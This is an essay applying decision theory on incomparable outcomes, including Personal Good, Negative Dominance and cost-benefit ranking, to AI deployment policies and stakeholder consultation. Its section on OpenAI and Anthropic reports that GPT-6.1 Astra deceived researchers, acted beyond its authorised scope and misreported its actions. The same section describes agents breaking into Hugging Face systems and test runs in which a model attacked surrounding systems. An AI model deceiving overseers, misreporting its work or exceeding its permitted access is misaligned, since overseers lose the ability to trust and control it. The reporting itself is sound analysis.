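Someone might object to the second step that (a+, a+) is better than (a, b), because when the coin lands heads, Lottery 2 gives the first person a+ instead of a, which is better, and the second person a+ instead of b, which is not worse. But the rule behind this objection, "better for someone and worse for nobody", produces a cycle when lives are incomparable. Let b+ be a slightly improved banker's life. The rule puts (a+, b) above (a, a+), (a, a+) above (b+, a), (b+, a) above (b, b+), and (b, b+) above (a+, b). A safe rule has to require that the outcome be at least as good for everyone. Such a rule does not put (a+, a+) above (a, b), because a+ is not at least as good as b.

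### Two communities

The same conflict can arise between two deployment policies. Suppose a company is about to release a model in two communities. Under the split policy, a coin toss decides which community gets general release (G) and which gets limited release (L). Under the uniform policy, the toss decides which kind of release both communities get. A single safeguard fund can serve both communities, so general release comes with the fund (G+) under the uniform policy.

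| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Split policy, first community | G | L |
| Split policy, second community | L | G |
| Uniform policy, both communities | G+ | L |

Each community has the same chance of limited release under both policies, but general release is better under the uniform policy. The uniform policy is therefore better according to Personal Good, provided that the fund leaves no resident worse off. If the company paid for the fund with a levy that hurt some residents, the principle would not apply.

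Adding up the benefits and harms in both communities gives these totals:

| Outcome | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Split policy, heads or tails | 14 | 7 |
| Uniform policy, heads | 21 | 12 |
| Uniform policy, tails | 8 | 2 |

General release with the fund in both communities is better than the split outcome at weights below 1.4, and limited release in both is better than it at weights above 1.2. Ana's range of 0.8 to 1.5 includes both thresholds, so she does not rank either outcome of the uniform policy against the split outcome. By Negative Dominance, the uniform policy is not better.

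But if Ana judges policies by their average results, she will rank the uniform policy higher. Its average benefit is 14.5 and its average harm is 7, so it beats the split policy at every weight. The group's averaged range, from 1.05 to about 1.47, gives the same ranking. The method both use therefore violates Negative Dominance, and anyone who wants to keep it has to explain why that is acceptable.

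The argument works even if each resident of a community can easily compare outcomes for their own life. A release might help some residents and hurt others, and the outcomes might become incomparable only when someone weighs one group against the other. Tarsney and colleagues extend their proof to such cases by replacing the two people with groups. They assume that for at least some pairs of distributions, swapping one for the other within a group always produces incomparable outcomes, whatever happens to everyone else. G and L meet this condition on Ana's ranking because the swap always changes the total benefit by 6 and the total harm by 5.

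They then argue that Personal Good also helps to rank lotteries. A complete ranking of outcomes does not guarantee a complete ranking of lotteries, since it may leave open how much risk to accept. Their proof splits a lottery into equally likely outcomes and replaces the people in each outcome with different possible people, without changing how good that outcome is. It then moves everyone into the first outcome and leaves the others empty. Nobody's chances change in this step, so Personal Good implies that the new lottery is equally good. Two lotteries rearranged in this way differ only in their first outcome, so ranking their first outcomes also ranks the lotteries.

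This proof covers lotteries with finitely many outcomes and probabilities that are fractions. It also assumes transitivity and that any large enough group of possible people could have lives that add up to an equally good outcome. People who think that outcomes with different people can never be compared will reject the second assumption. Tarsney and colleagues consider this part of their case weaker than the rest.

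### The earlier puzzle about one person

In 2010, Caspar Hare published a puzzle about a single person's choice, known as opaque sweetening. One version has a community and two sealed envelopes. A coin toss has decided which envelope contains G and which contains L. The company adds a safeguard fund to the second envelope, and the fund takes effect if that envelope contains general release (G).

| | Heads | Tails |
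|---|---|---|
| First envelope | G | L |
| Second envelope | L | G+ |

The second envelope seems better because it offers equal chances of G+ and L instead of G and L. But if the coin landed heads, Ana is choosing between L and G, and if it landed tails, she is choosing between G+ and L. She cannot rank either pair, so she knows she would not prefer the second envelope whichever way the coin landed.

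Ana can conclude that the second envelope is not better only if she accepts a principle that compares the two options within each state of the world. Hare, Ralf Bader and Wlodek Rabinowicz all reject such a principle. The principle conflicts with stochastic dominance, which is the standard used in Personal Good applied to a single ranking. Under stochastic dominance, one lottery is better than another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. The second envelope meets this condition, so it is better than the first by this standard.

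Negative Dominance is weaker because it applies only when no outcome of one option is better than any outcome of the other, even across different states. It does not apply to the envelopes, since G+ in the second is better than G in the first. Tarsney and colleagues derive a contradiction from this weaker principle by adding another person, so that no outcome of Lottery 2 is better than any outcome of Lottery 1. Someone who escapes Hare's puzzle by refusing to compare options state by state therefore still faces theirs.

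### What happens to Independence

Negative Dominance is also a problem for a single person who knows her own tastes. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, imagines a consumer who likes both apples and oranges but cannot say whether gaining four apples and losing two oranges would be better than keeping what she has. She also cannot say whether gaining four oranges and losing two apples would be better.

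Suppose she is offered a coin toss between the two exchanges. On average she gains one apple and one orange, which she would gladly accept if it were certain. But she will end up with one of the exchanges, and she prefers neither to what she has now. Negative Dominance therefore implies that she should not prefer the coin toss to keeping what she has.

She could reply that averages are a poor guide to gambles involving two goods at once. Lederman shows that she reaches the same result without them if she accepts Independence, an axiom about mixing lotteries. It requires that if she mixes two lotteries with the same chance of the same third lottery, she ranks the mixtures as she ranked the originals. Suppose she also values any gamble in one fruit at its average. Write (4, −2) for gaining four apples and losing two oranges:

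1. A coin toss between gaining and losing four apples is as good as no change. So is the same gamble with oranges.
2. By Independence, equal chances of (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) are also as good as no change.
3. Replace (−4, 0) with (−4, 4), and (0, −4) with (4, −4). Each replacement adds four pieces of fruit, so the lottery is now better than no change.
4. (4, 0) and (4, −4) differ only in oranges, so equal chances of them are as good as (4, −2). Likewise, (0, 4) and (−4, 4) are together as good as (−2, 4).
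5. By Independence, a coin toss between (4, −2) and (−2, 4) is better than no change, which Negative Dominance forbids.

Lederman also proves a similar result for a consumer who dislikes risk, as long as she finds each one-fruit gamble equal to some sure amount between its best and worst results, and any intermediate amount equal to some gamble between a better and a worse one. The argument needs two unranked exchanges in opposite directions that together would leave her better off. Choosing the uniform policy over the split policy has the same structure. It brings 7 more units of benefit and 5 more of harm if the coin lands heads, and 6 fewer units of benefit and 5 fewer of harm if it lands tails.

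Lederman gives up Independence and constructs a consistent theory that keeps both incomplete preferences and Negative Dominance. Ana's method keeps Independence, because any ranking that requires every weight to agree on the averages satisfies it. But giving up Independence would not save incomparability from the two-person argument, which does not depend on Independence.

### Completeness and Independence in a group

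A group may want its ranking to be both complete, so that it can settle every decision, and consistent with Independence. Danan (2021), in *Partial utilitarianism*, proves that it cannot have both under some further conditions. As in the extension of Harsanyi's theorem, each stakeholder has a set of utility functions. The extension dealt with one fixed group of people, whereas Danan wants a single rule that works for any sets they might have. Danan (2022), in slides also titled *Partial Utilitarianism*, lists the conditions, in addition to a transitive group ranking:

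- **Pareto Indifference:** if every utility function of every person gives x and y the same value, the group ranks them equal.
- **Irrelevant alternatives:** this is Arrow's independence condition, with the values from people's utility functions in place of their rankings.
- **Completeness and Independence:** the group's ranking satisfies both.
- **Non-Triviality:** the rule does not always rank everything equal.

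No rule meets all of these conditions. The proof uses two consequences of the other conditions. First, the group's ranking of two options depends only on the range of leads that each person's utility functions give one option over the other. Second, if the group judges x at least as good as y, it must still do so when everyone's range of leads narrows.

G+ leads G by 0.5 for each stakeholder at any weight. If G+'s lead instead ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 for each stakeholder, their utility functions would favour G exactly as much as G+, so a complete ranking would have to tie the two. Narrowing each range back to 0.5 preserves the tie, so the group treats the safeguard fund as worthless. The same reasoning ties every other pair.

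If the group gives up completeness but keeps Independence and the full Pareto principle, it must choose one or more ways of weighting people, and rank two policies only if every weighting gives the same ranking whichever utility function is used for each person. Averaging the stakeholders' ranges is the special case in which everyone has equal weight.

If the group instead gives up most of Independence, it can score each option by each person's least favourable utility function and the least favourable weighting of people. Danan derives this rule by keeping Independence only for mixtures with options that give everyone the same utility, and requiring the group to be averse to inequality. In the example, with people weighted equally, L scores about 2.53 and G+ scores 1.70, so L comes first. The rule reaches a decision by always using the heaviest weight on harm that each person accepts, which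 is 1.5 for Ana, even though she accepts 0.8 just as much.

Danan also combines the two rankings. The group uses the incomplete ranking where it can compare the options, and the complete one only where it cannot. This formalizes recording stakeholders' views in one ranking and deciding with another. At least one ranking satisfies each condition, but no single ranking satisfies them all.

### Giving up Negative Dominance

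Tarsney and colleagues think the most natural response for people who want to keep incomparability is to reject Negative Dominance. Such people can say that how things go for each individual is what fundamentally matters, and that the overall value of an outcome only summarizes this. Comparing summaries can miss that one lottery improves everyone's chances. A theory of population ethics that Gustafsson proposed in 2020 already takes this approach, although he does not discuss the point.

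The drawback of rejecting Negative Dominance is that a group may have to call one policy better than another while knowing that none of its possible results will be better. If the company chooses the uniform policy, it can never claim that the result was better than what the split policy would have produced. Rejecting Negative Dominance also means rejecting the views of Miriam Schoenfield, Ryan Doody and others who compare options state by state, because their principle implies Negative Dominance.

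A weaker principle allows one lottery to be better than another only if, on every admissible completion of the ranking, some outcome of the first is better than some outcome of the second. These outcomes can differ between completions. The uniform policy meets this condition because general release with the fund is better than the split outcome at any weight below 1.4, and limited release in both communities is better than the split outcome at any weight above 1.2. Tarsney and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that the weaker principle is compatible with Personal Good whenever the number of outcomes is finite.

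The principle fits best with John Broome's view that incomparability is indeterminacy among several complete rankings. On that view, it is determinate that one of the uniform policy's outcomes is better than the split outcome, even if it is indeterminate which one. This answers the argument, but it requires giving up assertive incompleteness, which Broome's view rules out. Ana could still use completions to calculate, but she would then need another explanation of why rankings she regards as false should together determine which policy is better.

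### Giving up Personal Good

Bader has told Tarsney and colleagues that he would reject Personal Good instead. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that a group can respect unanimous preferences either ex ante, before the uncertainty is resolved, or ex post, after it is resolved. Personal Good is an ex ante principle. A sceptic may doubt that a chance is good for anyone in itself, since the two communities will live with the release they get and gain nothing from the one they might have had.

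Egalitarians have a separate reason to doubt Personal Good. Suppose one lottery gives two people 1 unit each if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Another gives slightly more than 1 unit to only the first person on heads, and the same amount to only the second on tails. Personal Good favours the second lottery because it slightly improves both people's prospects, but that lottery guarantees that one of them will have much more than the other.

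This does not justify rejecting Personal Good in the case of the two communities, because the uniform policy always treats them alike. An egalitarian might instead say that the uniform policy's outcomes are comparable with the split outcome, and better, because they are more equal. Tarsney and colleagues reply that the improvement could then go to Lottery 1, whose outcomes are less equal. But Personal Good would then favour the less equal lottery, which again gives an egalitarian a reason to reject Personal Good. So someone who uses both replies can resist the argument, as long as she thinks the gain in equality is enough to rank outcomes that would otherwise be incomparable, though a small gain usually would not be enough.

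Tarsney and colleagues point out that none of these reasons for rejecting Personal Good has much to do with incomparability. A company that rejected it would also have to tell the two communities, awkwardly, that a policy is not better even though it improves every resident's prospects.

### Reasons to doubt the argument as a whole

Tarsney and colleagues concede that it seems odd for principles about lotteries to determine how an artist's life compares with a banker's. One would expect the value of lotteries to depend on the value of their outcomes, not the reverse. They also mention results showing that, for infinite populations, any complete ranking that satisfies fairly weak conditions cannot be described in finitely many words.

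Negative Dominance and Personal Good also conflict even when every outcome can be ranked, if the number of people is unlimited. Suppose a process stops at stage 1 with probability 1/3, at stage 2 with probability 2/9, at stage 3 with probability 4/27, and so on. The first stage creates one person, and each later stage creates twice as many as the one before. Under the first lottery, people created at the last stage have lives worth −1 and everyone else has a life worth 1. If the process stops at stage 3, four people have bad lives and three have good ones, for a total of −1, and the total is the same wherever the process stops. The second lottery reverses good and bad lives, so its total is always 1.

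Anyone who comes to exist has a two-thirds chance of a good life under the first lottery and a one-third chance under the second. Personal Good therefore favours the first, even though every outcome of the second has a higher total. A person who ranks outcomes by their totals has to give up one of the principles, even though all the outcomes are comparable. No company will face this choice, but the example weakens the case for treating both principles as beyond question in ordinary cases.

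### Better outcomes and reported judgements

If the company finds both principles convincing anyway, it would have a reason to think Ana is mistaken when she denies that either G+ or L is at least as good as the other. But the argument does not show whether G+ is better, L is better or they are equal. To fill the gap in her ranking, the company would have to add one of those judgements, and she has made none of them.

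If the argument convinced Ana herself, her incompleteness might stop being assertive but remain, because she would still not know how the two outcomes compare. The company could show her the case of the two communities and ask which principle she would give up. That would test her assertion more severely than asking her again to rank the pair.

The argument is about which outcomes are better, but a group ranking may also record what stakeholders judge. An accurate record of Ana's answer includes the gap even if her answer is wrong. Neither principle about lotteries implies that the company may correct stakeholders when it believes it has found an error in their values, so the company would need that further premise to replace her answer.

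If the company accepts Personal Good, it can choose the uniform policy over the split policy without ranking G+ and L, because the uniform policy improves each community's prospects.

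## How do real AI deployment decisions treat outcomes that people will not rank?

A company can also avoid ranking two outcomes by checking each policy against a minimum standard. OpenAI justified two major decisions this way in 2026, while Anthropic moved from a fixed standard towards weighing risks against benefits. Whether such decisions accommodate someone like Ana depends on whom the company consulted, whether those people could decline to rank the outcomes, how the company responded if they declined, and whether it presented its choice as a ranking.

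### OpenAI's minimum standards

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had become the first OpenAI model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

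OpenAI released the model anyway because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk of severe harm enough to meet its own standard. It would initially give the advanced cybersecurity capabilities only to a small group of testers, and later to more people doing defensive work. According to *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian news report in Standart, a limited number of organisations received GPT-6 Astra first, and paying ChatGPT subscribers were to follow within days. The version they received refuses advanced requests, such as writing a working attack on a software flaw.

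OpenAI published evidence about the safeguards. When testers tried to trick the models into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test based on an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. These results come from the company's own tests and help show whether Astra met the standard, but they do not show that releasing it was better than holding it back.

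Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the limits as a way to help companies prevent attacks without empowering attackers. This description includes a benefit and a harm, but not how much harm a given benefit would justify. Fortune added that OpenAI regards sales for defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, so the company judging the safeguards also stood to gain from a release.

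A minimum standard may not settle the comparison that a stakeholder has declined to make. Suppose a company accepts any policy whose harm is no greater than 6. All four options in the running example pass, so the company still has to choose between G+ and L. If the limit is 2, only L and H pass, and Ana, Ben and Cleo all prefer L to H. The company can then decide without anyone weighing harm against benefit, but whoever set the limit has ruled out G+ on behalf of two people who do not rank it below L.

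Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond its assigned tasks. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*, a Romanian report based on Reuters, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model had improved in some respects, such as avoiding tasks less often, but fell short on staying within its authorised scope and on telling users what it had done. OpenAI gave no new release date.

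People may be unable to rank a new model against the old one when it is better in some respects and worse in others. In Jain's account, the new model failed to reach a required level, and its improvements elsewhere did not make up for that. She did not describe the two models as impossible to rank.

### Anthropic's move from a limit to weighing

Anthropic used to have a fixed limit too. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped this commitment. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund call the new version the policy's most significant update yet.

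Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. Governments had been slow to act on AI safety, and a company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place alone. It had also proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed one of the policy's capability thresholds. For example, Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

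This uncertainty was about a fact, not about how to compare two outcomes. But it shows how a gap that evidence could in principle close, as Ben expects it could close his, may stay open in practice because the evidence always arrives too late. When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards by default.

The latest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on 8 July. It still includes demanding standards, but it presents them as recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to meet them alone. The company argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on its own models, which must explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

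Someone can apply a fixed limit without deciding how much benefit makes up for a unit of harm, but she needs at least a rough idea to weigh risks against benefits. Suppose a new stakeholder, Nora, accepts any weight from 1.5 to 1.8. General release scores 1.0 at the lower end and −0.8 at the upper end, while holding the model back always scores zero, so she cannot rank the two. If the company asked whether she believed the benefits of general release justified its risks, she would have to say no. So would someone with a weight of 2, who thinks general release is worse than holding the model back. To tell their views apart, the company would again have to ask directly whether release is worse.

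Under Anthropic's policy, its own experts draft the report, other staff comment on it, and the company usually seeks comments from trusted outsiders. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with some oversight of the process, must also approve the report if it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose similar risks.

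In some cases, outside experts must review the report and publish their disagreements with it. A reviewer could write that the risks and benefits cannot be ranked, but the policy has no separate category for that answer and no rule for how the company should respond to it.

The current policy still requires Anthropic to delay development and deployment in one situation. This is when it has built, or is about to build, a model that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic must then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. Version 3.0 removed a general obligation to pause, but Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate.

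### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next AI model by at least six weeks, although the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, describes this as a pause on the release. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company moved pre-training, the first main stage of training, from November to January. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by then.

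Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model from theft and to make it follow human intentions and values more reliably. Like the safeguard fund, this work improves one of the outcomes, so it helps people who could not rank the original pair only if the improvement is large enough.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the delay, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable. If stopping is infeasible, it is not an option and nobody has to rank it, but calling it undesirable ranks it below continuing. Amodei defends that ranking by citing AI's benefits, the danger of authoritarian states building it first, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

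Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading. They called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors. People who call for a ban normally do rank the outcomes. Instead of a ban, Amodei has proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait.

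### A compromise does not rank the original options

The waiting period is a compromise between a ban and no restriction, and OpenAI's limited cyber access is a compromise between giving the full capabilities to every customer and giving them to no one. A company may choose such a compromise because it has ranked all three options and likes the compromise best, so the choice alone does not show that the company could not rank the two extremes.

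Nora's case shows what a compromise can achieve. She cannot rank G against H, but she prefers L to both:

| Option | Score at w = 1.5 | Score at w = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|
| General release (G) | 1.0 | −0.8 |
| Limited release (L) | 2.5 | 2.2 |
| Hold the model back (H) | 0 | 0 |

If the company adds L to a menu that contained only G and H, Nora has a best option, and the company can choose it without a coin toss. But she still does not rank G against H. If the vetting scheme failed and L were no longer available, the company would again have to choose between G and H, and having chosen L would not help it decide.

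A compromise does not always provide a best option. Ana could not rank the staged release M against either G+ or L, so adding M to her menu gave the company a third maximal option and no new reason to pick any of them. To find out whether a compromise is best, a company needs to ask stakeholders to compare it with each of the original options. The company should also keep their answers about the original pair, in case the compromise fails or is temporary. OpenAI, for example, plans to widen access to Astra's advanced cyber capabilities, so it will have to decide again who should have them.

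### Who could have declined to rank?

The published accounts of these decisions give similar answers to the questions about consultation:

| Decision | Whose judgement the company used | A way to answer that outcomes cannot be ranked | How the company presented its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release GPT-6 Astra with limited cyber access | Experts and people who tested its safeguards | None described | The safeguards met a standard |
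| Drop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal testers | None reported | The model fell short of a standard |
| Approve an Anthropic Risk Report | Staff, trusted outsiders and, in some cases, external reviewers | None described | The benefits justify the risks, or they do not |
| Delay Anthropic's next model | Not reported | None reported | Slowing down is better than either stopping or keeping the same pace |

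None of these accounts describes a survey or vote in which people affected by the decision compared the possible outcomes. No one is known to have had a way to record a refusal to rank, so how either company would have treated one is unknown. Staff may have expressed doubts in private about whether the outcomes could be ranked, but nothing published shows that either company believed they could not be, and each gave other reasons for its choice.

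Two companies are also a small sample, and their decisions are not evidence of how EU AI law, citizens' assemblies or other public consultations treat people who will not rank outcomes. These processes have their own rules and forms, and some may record refusals to rank.

### Choices made before deployment

By the time a company decides whether to release a model, it has already made many choices that affect the public. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, go through the development of an AI system and identify the points where stakeholders could help to decide:

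| Stage | What a group could decide |
|---|---|
| Authorisation | Whether anyone should build the system for this use, and what standards it must meet |
| Data | Which kinds of data to include or leave out |
| Labelling | How to combine conflicting descriptions of the same example |
| Design and training goals | How to balance accuracy against energy use, fairness or ease of explanation |
| Alignment | Which values should guide the system's answers |
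| Evaluation | Whether the finished system has met the standards |
| Use | Which information sources and principles should shape its answers |

They argue that a few people usually make these choices, and that methods from social choice theory could let everyone affected take part. They do not test these theoretical proposals on real stakeholders.

At the authorisation stage, each stakeholder could state the minimum requirements a system must meet for them to accept it. For instance, people might accept software that filters job applications only if it showed little bias. Bachmann and colleagues suggest combining numerical limits by taking something like the median, which reduces the influence of extreme answers.

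A group can also use the median when some people cannot give an exact number. Suppose one stakeholder would accept harm of up to 3, another would accept up to 5, and Ana will say only that her limit lies between 1 and 6. The median limit then lies between 3 and 5, wherever Ana's limit falls in that range. L, with a harm of 1, and M, with a harm of 3, therefore pass, and both forms of general release, with a harm of 6, fail. The group would need to ask Ana for more detail only about a policy whose harm was above 3 and no higher than 5.

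A group that sets limits in advance still needs to use judgement later. Bachmann and colleagues note that it may be unclear whether a finished system has met a requirement, and that the group may then have to decide together. Anthropic had the same difficulty with its capability thresholds. A group should let people answer "not yet clear" to such questions, and keep that answer separate from "these outcomes cannot be ranked", because more testing could resolve only the first.

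Labelling can also hide the reason for a gap. When people disagree about whether a message is harmful, developers may keep the split as a "soft label" instead of forcing a single answer. The soft label shows how the answers were divided, but not whether any one person was undecided. A label of 50% harmful could mean that half the people were sure the message was harmful and half were sure it was not, or that everyone was undecided and picked an answer at random.

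Choosing the values that guide a system raises a similar problem. Bachmann and colleagues discuss Collective Constitutional AI, which uses public input to write the principles that developers train a model to follow. They object that it offers no formal guarantees about how it combines people's views, and suggest treating the task as an election in which several principles win. If people voted by approving principles, someone who could not rank privacy against openness might approve both. Her ballot would be the same as that of someone who thought the two equally good, or who preferred one but found both acceptable.

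Once a system is in use, a group usually has no time to deliberate before each answer. Bachmann and colleagues therefore propose that people agree on general principles beforehand. Those principles would need to cover conflicts between two considerations that the group has not ranked, or the system will settle them in a way nobody chose.

### When a model of the public leaves out refusals

Bachmann and colleagues also describe the finished system as a rule that turns a request and the stakeholders' stated preferences into an answer. They assume that each person's statement, which may be only a sentence or a few examples, can be used to compare two possible answers. Developers could make these comparisons by training software to score every answer on the person's behalf. Like the scores that analysts derive from forced choices, these scores would produce ties but no unranked pairs.

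The difference between a tie and a refusal to rank matters when a group checks whether the system treats people's views properly. Bachmann and colleagues propose Pareto efficiency as one test. If everyone considers one result at least as good as another, and someone considers it strictly better, the system should not select the other. Suppose Ben and Cleo both prefer L to G+. If Ana calls the two equal, the test rules out G+. If she leaves them unranked, it does not, because she has not judged L at least as good as G+. Software that recorded her refusal as a tie would therefore exclude G+, even though the test allows it given her real answer.

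Another of their tests, participation, requires that nobody gets a worse result by stating her preferences than by staying silent. For people with complete rankings, this is the same as requiring that the result with their input be at least as good as the result without it. The two requirements differ for Ana, who does not rank L against G+. If her answer led the company to choose L instead of G+, the new result would be neither worse nor at least as good by her ranking. The system would pass the first version of the test and fail the second, so anyone using the test has to choose a version.

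### Forms that could record a refusal

Developers can collect feedback in forms other than scores or forced choices. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that feedback should be natural to give, informative about people's values and usable in training. It suggests that people could choose their own format, such as ranking only some of the options or rating an option "between 7 and 9". People could also explain their views in their own words, and a language model could turn the explanation into an incomplete ranking.

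A rating with a range would lose some of what Ana knows. Over her range of weights, G scores from 1.0 to 5.2, G+ from 1.5 to 5.7 and L from 2.5 to 3.2. All three ranges overlap, so an analyst who saw only the ranges could not rank any of these options. Ana is certain that G+ is better than G, because it scores half a point more at every weight, but the ranges do not show that the two scores rise and fall together.

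A partial ranking would preserve that judgement but would not show why Ana left L unranked against both. Her own words could show why, if whoever turned them into a ranking kept her explanation with it.

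## Should a group's rule require, permit or forbid a complete ranking?

Keeping Ana's explanation with her ranking helps only if the company has decided what to do with it. Its ranking rule could have one of three designs:

- **Require completeness:** the rule must rank every pair or declare a tie, whatever the stakeholders answered.
- **Permit gaps:** the rule may leave a pair unranked, but it may also rank a pair that a stakeholder says cannot be ranked.
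- **Forbid filling:** if enough stakeholders assert that a pair cannot be ranked, the rule must leave it unranked.

The company can still act under all three, because ranking and choosing are separate steps. A choice rule can select L by lot, vote or default even when the ranking rule must leave L and G+ unranked. The company then announces that it chose L, without claiming that L is better.

### Why a company might require completeness

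A complete ranking makes a company easier to hold to account. If the company publishes the ranking before it acts, anyone can check whether it carried out the top option. With an incomplete ranking in which G+ and L are both maximal, the company can pick whichever earns more money and truthfully say that no option ranked higher.

A complete ranking also treats similar cases alike. Suppose the company releases two nearly identical models. With one fixed weight on harm, both get the same policy, whereas if the company tosses a coin for each, they get different policies half the time, and customers may reasonably ask why.

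The remaining argument for requiring a complete ranking is that it prevents deadlock. A complete, transitive ranking of a finite menu always has a best option, so a board cannot keep the model off the market just by saying that it cannot decide.

However, all three arguments support having a firm choice rule without showing that the group must also rank every option. Suppose the company announces in advance that it will choose the least harmful of the maximal options. Outsiders can check whether it did, similar models get the same policy, and the rule always selects an option unless two tie for least harm. The board must agree on the rule before it knows the options, or it will deadlock over the rule instead.

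### How filling the gaps changes the result

Requiring completeness has a drawback even when it does not conflict with Pareto\*. Burone and Decancq (2026) measured this drawback in a survey, reported in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, a working paper from the University of Antwerp. They compared people rather than policies, because a government that wants to help the worst-off has to rank people by how well their lives are going.

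Their measure is equivalent income, the income that, with perfect health and social relations, would give someone a life exactly as good for her as her present one. A person who cannot rank some of these lives has a range of equivalent incomes instead of a single figure.

In February 2022, 2,050 Dutch adults compared their own lives with imaginary ones that had perfect health and social relations but less income. A woman with €2,000 a month, for example, would first compare her life with an imaginary one on €1,000. If she prefers the imaginary life, her equivalent income is below €1,000. If she then prefers her own life at €500 and answers "I don't know" at €750, the questions end, and her equivalent income is known only to lie between €500 and €1,000. People who never gave this answer answered up to ten questions, which usually narrowed the range to a few euros.

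In the survey, 26% of participants answered "I don't know". They spent longer on the questions they answered this way, which suggests that they were thinking about the comparison rather than rushing.

To rank everyone, Burone and Decancq turn each range into one number:

well-being = (1 − α) × lower end + α × upper end

The number α, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the upper end. Suppose the woman's neighbour has an equivalent income of exactly €700. If α is 0, the woman scores €500 and is worse off than her neighbour, but if α is 0.5, she scores €750 and is better off. Their order reverses when α passes 0.4, and her answers give no reason to choose one value of α over another.

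Burone and Decancq prove that a measure must use this formula if it meets four conditions:

- People with the same range have the same well-being.
- Raising one end of a range without lowering the other never reduces well-being.
- A rise at one end makes up for a fall at the other at a constant rate, which α determines.
- If the two ends coincide, well-being equals that income.

The third condition already contains most of the formula, so the theorem is less surprising than it may look. A company could reject the constant rate and use another formula, but that formula would also have to rank the woman above, below or level with her neighbour. The broader point therefore does not depend on the theorem.

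In the survey, the choice of α changed who counted as worst-off:

| | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average monthly income of the worst-off tenth | €1,606 | €1,111 | €1,075 |
| Share of the worst-off tenth who answered "I don't know" | 65% | 32% | 20% |
| Inequality in the whole sample (Gini coefficient, from 0 to 100) | 39.8 | 35.7 | 34.6 |

Only 42% of the people in the worst-off tenth at an α of 0 were still in it at an α of 1 (the paper gives 45% elsewhere). In practice, an α of 0 favoured people with wide ranges, many of whom had fairly ordinary incomes, over people whose answers clearly showed that they were badly off, even though it seems cautious to give priority to anyone who might be badly off.

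The method probably exaggerates this effect. About 5% of participants answered "I don't know" to the first question, so their recorded range ran from zero to their full income. Most of them would presumably prefer their own life to perfect health on €10 a month, but they were not asked. Further questions after the first "I don't know" would have narrowed these ranges and reduced, but not eliminated, the influence of α.

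The same formula works for deployment policies. The group's averaged range of weights on harm runs from 1.05 to about 1.47. Each option's lowest score comes from the highest weight, so choosing α amounts to choosing a weight. At an α of 0, L comes first, as it does under Danan's worst-case rule. At the seemingly neutral midpoint, an α of 0.5, G+ comes first, beating L by 2.95 to 2.74, although none of the three stakeholders judged G+ to be at least as good as L.

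A rule that permits gaps can still rank most pairs. Burone and Decancq ranked two people only if every α gave the same order, and they still ranked 89% of all pairs. As a compromise, they suggest requiring agreement only over a narrower range of α, such as 0.25 to 0.5. This ranks more pairs, but someone has to justify the range.

### The dispute over cost-benefit analysis

Regulators have long used cost-benefit analysis, which ranks all options by converting each one's benefits and costs into money and subtracting total costs from total benefits. US federal agencies have applied it widely since President Reagan issued an order on it in 1981. Matthew Adler and Eric Posner defend it as an aid to transparency and accountability, according to *Regulatory tool*, a review of their 2006 book in Issues in Science and Technology.

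In *Incommensurability and Valuation in Law*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes two claims that might count against such a method. The first is that people value things in different ways that do not reduce to a single larger value. The second, which he calls incommensurability, is that no single metric measures all human goods.

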